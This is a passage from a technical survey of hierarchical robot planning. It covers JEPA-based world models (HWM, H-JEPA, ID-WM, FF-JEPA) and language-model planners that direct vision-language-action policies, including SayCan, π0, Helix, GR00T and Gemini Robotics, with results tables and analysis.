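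In a further test, people supplied one extra picture showing the grasp, and the flat planner and HWM each succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The flat planner's model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, but without a subgoal its search kept heading straight for the final position. However, the much larger flat model of Zholus and colleagues sometimes completed pick-and-place from a final image alone.

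In simulation, HWM raised success on Push-T from 17% to 61% when the goal was 75 steps away. Extra model capacity doesn't explain this gain, because a flat model with slightly more parameters than the whole hierarchy scored 15%. In unfamiliar mazes with the most distant goals, success rose from 44% to 83%, but the size of this gain is less certain because the flat planner scored 63% at that distance in a separate comparison in the same work.

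The measured errors follow the pattern described in the section on compounding error. The low-level model was more accurate for forecasts of up to about one second. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, the high-level model was more accurate because it reached two seconds in one prediction, while the low-level model needed up to 16.

Compressing movements into macro-actions also raised success in the hardest mazes to 83%, from 37% when the high-level planner searched over the raw movements joined end to end. On the arm, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. With fewer, the planner couldn't produce a valid plan, and with many more, it proposed subgoals that the low-level planner couldn't reach by moving steadily towards them.

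The planner also has to stay within the range of macro-actions that real movements produce. An unrestricted search will find macro-actions for which the model wrongly predicts a perfect outcome, just as the upper agents of earlier hierarchical systems learned to exploit errors in their models. HWM therefore stores the 4,096 most recent macro-actions from training and limits the search to the middle 96% of their range in each dimension.

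### A separate latent space for each level

HWM's two models share a latent space, so its high-level goals contain the same kind of detail as its low-level ones. The high-level model covers more time per step but adds little state abstraction. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built the fuller version of LeCun's stack, with a separate representation for each level.

Level 1 encodes camera images. Level 2 takes every second state from level 1 and encodes it again, level 3 does the same with level 2, and so on. An action encoder at each level compresses the movements in between. In the simulated tasks one prediction covers 5 time steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. Every level $\ell$ has its own prediction loss and its own protection against collapse:

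$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{\tau=1}^{c} \left\| F^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell)}_{\le\tau},\, a^{(\ell)}_{\le\tau}\big) - z^{(\ell)}_{\tau+1} \right\|_2^2 + \lambda_\ell\, \mathrm{SIGReg}\big(Z^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the number of states the predictor takes as input, and $Z^{(\ell)}$ contains all the level's representations in the batch. The team summed the losses and trained all levels at once, so errors at the top level also updated the encoders at the bottom.

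In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to the place shown in a picture. A three-level system does the planning.

1. It encodes the present view and the goal picture at all three levels.
2. Level 3 looks for up to five macro-actions that end as close as possible to the goal, measured in its own latent space.
3. The state it predicts after the first macro-action, 20 time steps ahead, becomes the target for level 2.
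4. Level 2 looks for two smaller macro-actions that lead there. To compare its result with the target, it passes the result through level 3's encoder.
5. Level 2's first predicted state, 10 time steps ahead, becomes the target for level 1, which finds the motor commands.
6. The robot carries out 10 time steps of commands, looks again, and starts over.

The comparison in steps 4 and 5 can be written as

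$$a^{(\ell)*} = \arg\min_{a^{(\ell)}} \left\| E^{(\ell+1)}\big(\hat z^{(\ell)}\big) - \hat z^{(\ell+1)*}_1 \right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat z^{(\ell)}$ is the state that the lower level expects to reach and $\hat z^{(\ell+1)*}_1$ is the subgoal from above. The lower level doesn't have to match details that the upper encoder discards, so the robot can arrive at a subgoal on any foot.

The three-level planner searches over far fewer numbers than the flat planner. At the start of an episode, the flat planner chooses 23 blocks of commands with 40 numbers each, or 920 numbers. The three-level planner chooses 20 at the top, 8 in the middle and 80 at the bottom, or 108. All levels search by gradient descent, starting from random candidates and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to lower the distance.

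Zhang and colleagues compared stacks of different depths on 50 tasks per environment. In the four-room environment, a dot moves through rooms whose doors may be open or closed. In the cube environment, a robot arm lifts a cube and puts it down. The one-level system is LeWM, a JEPA that learns directly from pixels.

| Levels | AntMaze | Four rooms | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 18% | 41% | 32% | 40% |
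| 2 | 39% | 81% | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 96% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 63% | 80% | 55% | 1% |

On AntMaze, the three-level system succeeded four times as often as the flat system and used less planning compute. The drop at four levels could be due to chance on AntMaze alone, where the standard errors are 3.5 and 7.7 points, but the average also fell in the other three tests. The cube tasks are so short that the system skips the planners above level 2. The rise from 47% to 60% with a third level must therefore come from how that level changes training or from other planner settings.

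Zhang and colleagues think a shortage of training clips probably caused the Push-T failure. To train several levels together, every clip must be long enough to contain four states at the top level, which takes 16 time steps with one level, 61 with three and 121 with four. Push-T episodes average 125 steps, so they yield fewer clips as levels are added. The three-level system trained on 58% as many clips per pass through the data as the flat one, and the four-level system on 14%. HWM's accuracy on Push-T also fell at the same depths.

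The levels may also benefit from different kinds of data. A separate AntMaze experiment trained two levels one after the other, using a dataset of noisy, wandering movement and another of short, purposeful walks. Training level 1 on the wandering data and level 2 on the purposeful data gave 67% success, while the opposite assignment gave 2%. A plausible explanation is that a control level gains from training on many unusual movements, while a planning level needs examples of purposeful movement.

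### What the upper levels leave out

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts from the representations at each level, to find out what each level had kept. On AntMaze, the robot's position was easy to recover at every level, but its posture became harder to recover at higher levels. The four-room environment contains a dot that the agent controls and a second dot that moves smoothly but occasionally teleports. Higher levels also kept less information about the second dot, but they retained the position of the first.

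The teleporting dot shows why this happens without anyone specifying what to forget. The dot jumps every 35 time steps on average. A level-1 prediction covers 5 steps and includes a jump about one time in seven, but a level-4 prediction covers 40 steps and usually includes at least one. Keeping the dot's position at level 4 therefore increases prediction error, so training pushes the encoder to drop it.

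This selective forgetting happened only in some settings. The team compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each scene changed. In AntMaze, the four rooms, and a simulated humanoid, the fastest part changed 3 to 13 times as quickly as the slowest, and the upper levels dropped fast detail. In Push-T, the cube task, and recordings of real robot arms, the ratio was 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 kept nearly everything that level 1 had.

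This result is mixed for the tea robot. Steam and ripples change much faster than the kettle's position, so a tall stack should discard them. But a hand and the cup it carries move at about the same speed, so prediction alone does little to make the upper level keep the cup and discard the fingers. A fast-changing detail can also be important, such as the click of a kettle switch, which lasts an instant but determines the next step of the plan.

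### Changing only the measure of distance

Adding levels to the stack breaks a long task into shorter searches and lets the planner measure the distance to the goal in a more abstract space. To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues went back to flat planning. They used the level-1 model for all predictions and varied only the space in which the planner compared the predicted result with the goal.

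The choice of latent space matters because straight-line distance in a detailed one can be nearly useless for planning in a maze. When the team mapped the distance from every place in AntMaze to one chosen spot, the level-1 distances were almost the same everywhere except close to it, so they could not guide a planner that was far away. At the higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

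On AntMaze, measuring distance in at least one of the more abstract spaces improved flat planning at every stack depth, but much less than using the full hierarchy did. The three-level system reached at most 22% with flat planning, whichever space was used to measure distance, and 73% when all its levels planned. HWM, extended to three levels, reached only a little over half of that 73%, so the large gain needed both shorter searches and a more abstract space.

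In the four rooms, measuring distances in the abstract space raised flat planning from 9% to 39% in the two-level system. But a separately trained flat model scored 41% on the same tasks, so the abstract distances only made up for a level-1 space that joint training had made worse for comparing goals. With three levels, they raised flat planning from 43% to 71%, a real gain over the flat model. On the cube task, where the levels don't separate fast from slow, the abstract distances often made planning worse, and on Push-T they gave no clear benefit.

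The shorter searches have an advantage that doesn't depend on abstraction, because the distance to the next subgoal nearly always shrinks along the path of an expert solving the task. The distance to the final goal often stalls or grows for a while along the same path, as in any non-greedy task. The team scored how steadily each distance fell, with 1 for a perfectly steady fall. The distance to the final goal scored 0.48 to 0.75, and the distance to H-JEPA's subgoals scored 0.89 to 1.00.

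### Scenes that change between recordings

All of these simulated tasks have a fixed camera and background. When Zhang and colleagues moved to DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects differ every time, SIGReg no longer protected the model.

The reason is a subtler kind of collapse. Suppose the encoder draws one random point from a bell curve for each recording and outputs that point for every frame. The prediction error is zero because the representation never changes within a recording. SIGReg does not penalize this, because the points together follow a bell curve. The representation identifies the room but contains nothing about the arm. Zhang and colleagues proved that no penalty that looks only at the overall distribution of single representations can rule this out. On DROID, 75% of the variation in the representations was between recordings,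 compared with 28% in the cube task.

The remedy is an inverse-dynamics term. A small extra network $I$ receives two consecutive representations and has to work out which action came between them:

$$\hat a_t = I(z_t,\, z_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \operatorname{mean}_t \; \frac{\left\| \hat a_t - a_t \right\|_2^2}{d_a}$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the network's prediction, $d_a$ is the number of values in an action, and the mean runs over all consecutive pairs in a clip. If the two representations are identical, the network can't distinguish a movement to the left from one to the right, and the loss stays near 1 however large the batch. With the weight of 100 that the team used at level 1, this term adds about 100 to the total loss of a collapsed encoder, so training pushes the encoder to keep track of the arm. SIGReg is still necessary, because models trained without it collapsed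 at every weight tested for the new term.

This limits the method to recordings that include the robot's commands, which rules out most video. The team also tried a substitute that needs no commands, a small bonus for representations that change over time. It kept the encoder from freezing, but the resulting planners did no better than an arm that stayed still.

The DROID results come from an offline test in which no robot executed the plans. The team compared each planned gripper path with a human operator's path, on a scale from 0% for a motionless arm to 100% for the operator's own path. On 16 held-out pick-and-place clips, adding the inverse-dynamics term turned a useless flat planner into a strong one, and adding a second level improved it further with less compute. H-JEPA also beat HWM. The team chose clips with good lighting and clearly visible objects, so the set is easier than DROID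 as a whole.

Results on simulated tasks indicate how reliable this measure is. On the cube task, no plan below a certain score succeeded, but most plans above it failed too. In a drawer-closing task, higher scores correlated with more progress. A better score on DROID therefore suggests a better planner, but it cannot be converted into a success rate on a physical arm.

### Choosing among reachable states

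Both HWM and H-JEPA have to learn a representation of macro-actions and then keep the planner from exploiting it. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes macro-actions from the upper level. The upper model of its system, ID-WM, predicts where the agent could be 25 time steps from now, without reference to how it would get there.

The upper model in ID-WM is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample, here a future state, through a series of small corrections. If the corrections add no randomness, each noise vector always leads to the same state, so the planner can use a noise vector to specify a future state. When the robot is holding the kettle, one vector might lead to the kettle under the tap and another to the kettle on its base. A state with the kettle on the ceiling should be hard to reach from any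 likely noise vector, because the training data contains no such transition.

The planner searches over a sequence of noise vectors $z_0, \dots, z_{H-1}$ and penalises extreme values:

$$\min_{z_0,\dots,z_{H-1}} \left\| \hat s_H - s_g \right\|_2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max\big(0,\, |z_i| - \tau\big)^p\Big]$$

The first term is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. The second is zero as long as every number in the noise stays below a threshold $\tau$, and grows when any number exceeds it. Without the second term, the search can reach noise values that almost never occurred in training, which may produce impossible jumps. A second search then uses a low-level world model to look for the movements that lead from one predicted state to the next.

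On Push-T with random goals, ID-WM succeeded in 77% of trials and a flat planner in 21% when given exact positions instead of images. With rotated and shifted copies added to the training data, ID-WM reached 100%, while the best competing method, HIQL, reached 32%. Planning from images with random goals is still hard for ID-WM, which succeeded in 26% of trials.

ID-WM's advantage over HWM is less certain, because the two teams got very different results with the same methods. The table gives success on Push-T from images.

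| Distance to the goal | Flat planner, HWM's team | Flat planner, ID-WM's team | HWM, its own team | HWM, ID-WM's team | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 84% | 89% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 55% | 16% | 78% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 0% | 61% | 14% | 50% |

At 75 steps, ID-WM beats HWM by a wide margin in one team's trials but falls short of HWM's published score. HWM's team used different planner settings for each distance, which may explain some of the gap. In the H-JEPA experiments, a different flat model scored 40% at the same distance. Two-level models beat single-level ones at long distances in each team's trials, but these scores can't be used to rank the hierarchical methods against each other.

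Zhou and colleagues list speed as a weakness because each candidate plan requires running the diffusion model several times. They also expect the search to get harder as the state description grows, which is a concern for a kitchen full of objects.

### Learning the steps from demonstrations

Every system described so far starts from an image of the finished task. A person who wants tea has no photograph of the cup they will get, and a photograph wouldn't show that the water has to boil first. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search at the upper level with a second kind of prediction.

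Their system has two forward models. An ordinary world model learns to predict the effects of actions from recordings of movements, which may be clumsy. A subgoal predictor learns from demonstrations of the task that don't record the actions. Given the current state and the name of the task, it predicts what the scene will look like a little later if the task goes well. The system then uses the world model to search for movements that lead to that scene, and repeats the process from the new state. Planning takes less time than in HWM because the upper level doesn't search.

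The tests covered Push-T; LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen; and Basement, in which a four-legged robot must walk to one of 20 named objects in a model of a real building. FF-JEPA covered 82% of the target area on Push-T, against 41% for HWM. On Basement it succeeded in 82% of trials with a simple subgoal predictor and 91% with a diffusion model, against 29% for HWM. The diffusion version did better because it draws a new subgoal each time, so a robot stuck against a wall eventually gets one that frees it. On LIBERO-Goal the simple predictor scored 89%.

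Comparing FF-JEPA with HWM doesn't cleanly test one hierarchy against the other, because they received different information. HWM was given a goal image and no demonstrations, while FF-JEPA had seen people or programs complete the tested tasks. Diffusion Policy is a fairer comparison. It is a flat method that imitates demonstrations directly and also needs the actions. Diffusion Policy did slightly better than FF-JEPA on Push-T (86%) and LIBERO-Goal (94.5%), and worse on Basement (65%). FF-JEPA therefore nearly matched a method that had more information about each demonstration. It also kept much of its performance with a tenth of the demonstrations, which left one to seven per task on LIBERO-Goal.

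The method used to prevent collapse affected these scores as much as anything else. The table shows the simple predictor's results with four world models. SpecWM favours representations that change smoothly over time.

| World model's protection | Push-T (area covered) | LIBERO-Goal (success) | Basement (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 82% | 6.8% | 38.7% |
| Inverse dynamics | 48% | 89.0% | 58.2% |
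| SpecWM | 71% | 66.0% | 82.0% |
| Frozen pretrained encoder | 53% | 81.5% | 59.2% |

SIGReg alone falls short even on LIBERO-Goal, which takes place in one unchanging kitchen. Masip and colleagues found that its representation there held almost no usable information about the objects the arm had to move. On Push-T, by contrast, SIGReg captured the block's orientation far better than the other methods. No method was best in every environment, but a short test on 25-step goals identified the right one for each in advance.

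Without a goal picture, the system can only do tasks that someone has demonstrated. The team tested it on a fixed list of instructions and didn't try new ones. The movement recordings were also somewhat related to the tasks. On Push-T and LIBERO-Goal they were noisy attempts at similar tasks, and on Basement about half followed goals that included some of the test objects. All the trials ran in simulation, with two random seeds.

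## A reasoning model directing a fast robot policy

FF-JEPA can plan only tasks that someone has demonstrated, while a large language model can list sensible steps for jobs no robot has done. Most large robotics laboratories therefore use a language model as the planner, usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. The planner directs a smaller policy trained on robot movements.

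One argument for this division is that text and pictures are plentiful, while each hour of robot arm recordings takes an hour of a person's and a robot's time. It makes sense to use the scarce recordings for what a model can't learn from text.

Another argument for using two models is computing speed. A network with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and a computer has to read nearly all of it from memory for every output. Producing 200 outputs a second would require reading 2,800 gigabytes a second, but NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, can read only about 270. Eight outputs a second would require 112, which is within that limit. A network of 80 million parameters needs only 32 gigabytes a second even at 200 outputs a second. A robot's onboard computer can therefore run a large model slowly and a small one fast, but it can't run a large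 one fast.

### Which skill is useful and which is possible

The best-known early system of this type is SayCan. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled one-armed robot at Google a list of 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, helped to choose among them. Each skill $k$ got a score with two factors:

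$$\text{score}(k) = p_{\text{LM}}(\text{description of } k \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times v_k(s)$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The second is a value function trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it roughly equals the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state $s$.

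If the tea robot stands at the kitchen door with a sponge beside it and the kettle on the far worktop, the scores might look like this.

| Skill | Useful, by the language model | Possible, by the value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the kettle | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Go to the worktop | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

If the robot followed the language model's probabilities alone, it would close its gripper on empty air, and with the value function alone it would pick up the sponge. Multiplying the two scores sends it to the worktop. Once it arrives, the value of picking up the kettle might rise to 0.80 and the language model's probability to 0.70, giving a product of 0.56, the highest in the next round.

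Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team removed the value functions, which estimated what was possible, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%, so using them halved the planning errors.

The value function evaluated only the next skill, so the robot relied on the language model's knowledge of the usual order to avoid filling its one hand with a cup before it needed that hand for the tap. SayCan also assumed that every finished skill had succeeded. *Inner Monologue*, a follow-up from Google in the same year, gave the language model regular text updates on which skills had worked and what was in view. Each skill added to the list still needed training data for a policy and a value function.

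### How a vision-language-action model moves an arm

A VLA replaces the list with one network that accepts any instruction, though it may not carry it out well. Google introduced the first widely known VLA, RT-2, in 2023. RT-2 is a VLM adapted to output movements as tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models produce. It divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and assigns a token to each bin. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right in one step, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and a move of 1.2 cm to the right falls in bin 158, counting from zero. An action takes eight tokens: three for position, three for rotation, one for the fingers and one to stop.

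RT-2 could use what the VLM had learned from the web, but its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced only one to three actions a second. Later models work around this by predicting an action chunk, a run of future motor commands, all at once. π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 commands at a time. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second, so the network needs to run only once or twice a second. The robot reacts more slowly as a result. If it carries out 25 commands before getting a new chunk, it ignores half a second of camera images.

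Generating actions as tokens is slow for long chunks. A chunk of fifty commands with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens, and the network has to run once for every token. Compression helps, but a version of π0 that uses compressed tokens still took about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the original, which uses flow matching.

Flow matching turns random noise into a whole chunk at once, somewhat like the diffusion model in ID-WM. Training works as follows.

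1. Take a chunk $A$ from a demonstration and a block of random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size.
2. Pick a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$.
3. Give the network the mixture, $\tau$, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, which together form the observation $o$.
4. Train it to output the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

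$$\left\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \right\|^2$$

If one number in the chunk has a demonstrated value of 0.4 and the noise is −0.6, the direction is 1.0. At $\tau = 0.3$ the mixture is 0.12 − 0.42 = −0.30, and the network should still output 1.0. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the network's directions in ten steps of 0.1, which in this example lead from −0.6 to 0.4.

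Suppose half the demonstrators moved the arm round the left of a cereal box and half round the right. A network trained to output the commands directly by minimising its average error learns the path in between and hits the box, for the same reason that a pixel predictor blurs steam. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one.

The ten steps add little time because only a small, separate part of π0 runs at each step. This part handles actions and has about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. The rest of the model processes the images and the instruction once. The whole computation took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

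A basic VLA of this kind takes the current images and one instruction and predicts about a second of movement. It keeps no record of earlier steps, so once the lid is closed, it may put a second teabag in the pot. A higher-level system has to keep track of what has already been done.

### Passing down sentences

Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM of about 3 billion parameters to direct π0. The VLM reads the user's request and the camera images and writes a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", which π0 carries out. The VLM writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks, so a person can correct the robot halfway through a job.

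To train the upper model, the team needed user requests, which robot demonstrations don't usually include. The team cut the recordings into short labelled segments. A large VLM then looked at each segment and made up a request, an objection or a change of mind that the segment would be a good response to. For a segment labelled "pick up the lettuce", the request might be for a vegetarian sandwich. The upper model learned to predict the label from the request and the picture.

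As a result, it mostly issues commands that π0 was trained on. On clearing tables, making sandwiches and packing groceries, Hi Robot followed instructions about 40% more accurately than the same policy did when directed by GPT-4o, a much larger general model without such training. GPT-4o tended to lose track of the scene once the arm began to move, and once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

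π0.5, the VLA that Huang and colleagues later steered with a symbolic planner, does both jobs with one network. Given images and "clean the kitchen", the network first writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then takes that sentence as its instruction and produces a chunk of movements. Physical Intelligence trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, mixed with a much larger amount of data from other robots, the web and labelled subtasks. In 2025 the company tested it in homes that it had never seen, on cleaning jobs that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. That is about as long as making tea, although a plate left on the counter does less harm than a mistake with boiling water.

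### Passing down vectors

A planner that instructs the fast policy in sentences has to reduce the scene to a few words. Helix (2025), from the humanoid robot company Figure, passes a vector instead, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The vector comes from the slow part, a VLM with 7 billion parameters that runs 7 to 9 times a second. The fast part has 80 million parameters. It takes the latest vector and its own camera images, and 200 times a second it outputs 35 numbers that control the fingers, wrists, torso and head. Figure calls the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after Kahneman's distinction, which LeCun also borrowed.

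Each vector stays in use for 22 to 29 fast commands, so it is always slightly out of date. Figure included this delay in training by giving the fast part vectors computed from older images than the ones it was processing. It trained both parts together on about 500 hours of recordings. When the fast part makes an error, training also adjusts the slow part through the vector, so the slow part learns to produce vectors the fast part can use.

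In January 2026 Figure added a third, even faster network to Helix. It has about 10 million parameters, runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot's whole body balanced. With it, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help in a four-minute run.

*NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar design, a VLA for humanoid robots. Its VLM, which has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters, runs 10 times a second, and a flow-matching network below it produces 120 commands a second in chunks of 16. The model was trained on first-person human videos, real and simulated robot recordings, and synthetic data. It beat leading imitation methods in simulated tests on several robot bodies.

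| System | Slow model | What it passes down | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | 3 billion parameters, about 1 Hz | A sentence | π0, 3.3 billion parameters, commands at up to 50 Hz |
| π0.5 | The same network as the fast policy, run less often | A sentence | Commands at 50 Hz |
| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | One vector | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz | A set of vectors | About 0.9 billion parameters, commands at 120 Hz |

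The slow models in Helix and GR00T N1, called System 2, do less planning than that name suggests. They run 7 to 10 times a second on the current view and a fixed instruction, and they mainly interpret the scene for the controller. Neither writes out a full plan, like the ten-line one for making tea. For a long task, something else has to change the instruction when a step is done. Hi Robot and π0.5 have a higher level that does this, but it chooses only the next command, much as SayCan did.

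### A reasoning model that calls the robot as a tool

Google DeepMind's recent systems use a separate model as an explicit planner. In September 2025 the company released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM for "embodied reasoning", meaning reasoning about physical scenes and actions. The model can call a VLA and other tools the way a program calls a function. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of sorting rubbish into compost, recycling and trash, where the planner has to look up the local rules online, recognise the objects, and then direct the movements. Even in that release the boundary between the levels wasn't strict, because the VLA could itself split a longer task into short segments before moving (Google DeepMind, 2025).

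The second generation came out on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that observes the room, plans the steps, directs the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. It can handle tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions, correct a failed step, and divide work among several robots.

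A planner of this kind has to detect when a step has finished. Otherwise, the robot might carry a half-full kettle to the base or let the water overflow. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model scored 91.3% on finding the moment an event happens in a video, detects failures from video, and responds in less than a second. That response time is slow compared with a controller's but fast enough for most steps in making tea.

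The movements the planner directed were less dependable. Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA, can control a whole humanoid, including its fingers. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that with simple two-fingered grippers it succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place tests and 90% of precise insertions. With a five-fingered hand it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but screwed one in only 36% of the time and closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts. When a plan includes closing a bag with that hand, the first attempt will usually fail.

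On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA meant to do better on such tasks. The company tested it on more than 200 of them, including tying a bow on a gift box and measuring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that these are laboratory results.

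The increases are relative, so the robot's actual success rates can't be worked out from them. A gain of 30% could take a task from 10% to 13% or from 70% to 91%. The few tasks with published rates differ widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports increases from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 5% to 100% for serving pastries with tongs.

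### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also worked on car production lines. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial with the robot maker Apptronik at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, a job called kitting. The embodied reasoning model followed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

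The trial shows that the two-level design can be used outside the laboratory. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that after a few weeks of further training, performance hardly dropped when the robot moved to the real line. But Mercedes-Benz and its partners call the trial a proof of concept, and much of what a factory would need to know is missing. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists four things Google hasn't disclosed: the number of trials, how long the robot ran without a break, how often a person stepped in, and how its pace compared with a worker's.

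The number of trials matters because 96% could be 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. The robot's true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to nearly 100% in the first case, but only from about 95% to 97% in the second.

Human help matters more, because if people put dropped brackets back without reporting it and the trial counted those as successes, the robot's own success rate was lower than 96%. Even if nobody helped, a 4% failure rate may be too high for a production line. A robot that places one bracket every 20 seconds would fail about 58 times in an eight-hour shift, or about once every eight minutes. How serious this is depends on whether the reasoning model notices the mistakes and the robot can fix them. If the trial counted each bracket as one task, a container that needs ten would be right only about two times in three without corrections.

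Kitting is a modest test of planning because the production line sets the order of parts and leaves the reasoning model little to decide. It does test well whether a slow model and a fast one can work together for a long time, but how long they did so is one of the missing figures.

### GR00T 2 and the value of checking

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, a day before Google's release. It is a world action model, which predicts future camera images and the robot's commands together in one diffusion network. Videos of people contain no motor commands, but the network can still learn to predict images from them. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, also for Huxiu, that the training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of people working with a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. As NVIDIA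 increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

NVIDIA used a reasoning model to direct GR00T 2. The model planned the task, checked progress, and called other tools if a part fell or the work stopped. In a test with 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toy, robots with the reasoning model succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy, compared with 71 to 84 times for GR00T 2 alone.

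The reasoning model could produce that whole gain without better plans, by reliably spotting failures and restarting the failed step. If an attempt succeeds 71% of the time and failures are independent, one retry raises the total to 92% and a second raises it to 98%. Starting from 84%, one retry is enough to reach 97%. The upper level would still be contributing, since a policy that sees only a second or so of movement can't detect whether the toy is finished. But the arithmetic holds only for failures the robot can undo, such as a dropped wheel, and not for ones like spilled water.

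The policy under the reasoning model still has to run quickly. NVIDIA's smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on the computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, or roughly eight predictions a second. A separate whole-body controller turns the predictions into motor commands at a much higher rate. With the reasoning model on top, such a robot has three levels.

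### Levels that don't learn from each other

Google DeepMind's reasoning model and its VLA are separate models, and GR00T 2 takes instructions from a general reasoning model that NVIDIA hasn't trained into it. This separation lets a laboratory improve one model without retraining the other, as Google DeepMind did when it replaced its VLA in November, and lets a person read the instructions that pass between them. AI agents can use GR00T 2 through a programming interface (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*), so a developer can also change the planner.

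The drawback is that neither model learns from the other's failures. If the VLA drops the kettle whenever it lifts it by the lid knob, the planner may keep issuing that instruction, because movement errors never change the planner's weights. The VLA also gets no practice at the skills the planner requests most often. Helix and GR00T N1 avoid the problem by training the slow and fast parts together, and π0.5 by being one network, but most of these systems learn from recordings made before the robot starts work. None of them has the loop in which Sutton's agent finds that a skill is useful, practises it, and plans with the improved version.

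SayCan used a value function to estimate what the robot could do from its current state. Newer planners have to judge this from images and text. Google DeepMind now tests this judgment with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark described by Parada that measures whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible, ask a person for help when it is uncertain, and refuse to call the VLA for an unsafe action.

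Like a symbolic planner, the reasoning model can only arrange skills that the policy below it has. This limit is harder to notice with a VLA, which accepts any sentence, than with SayCan, which had 551 descriptions, but it still applies. On 50 tasks that a target robot had never done, GR00T 2 averaged 40% with no demonstrations. Docca reports that it completed 40 of the 50 at least once, so it could do most of the tasks, but few of them reliably. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. According to 易, the five demonstrations take less than three minutes of robot time, and the extra training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

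Adding a skill with five demonstrations takes far less effort than training a SayCan policy and value function, but someone still has to notice that the skill is missing and know how to demonstrate it. GR00T 2 can also learn from demonstrations by a person or another robot. It reached 65% on a chemistry task, placing a filter paper in a funnel and wetting it, after watching only people. But people supply both the demonstrations and the words for them, so a planner that gives its instructions in sentences still cannot request a useful action that has no name.

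The design also assumes that a model large enough to plan is too slow to move the robot. General models have begun to control robots directly, but in simulation GPT-6 Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision.

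## One general model with no levels built in

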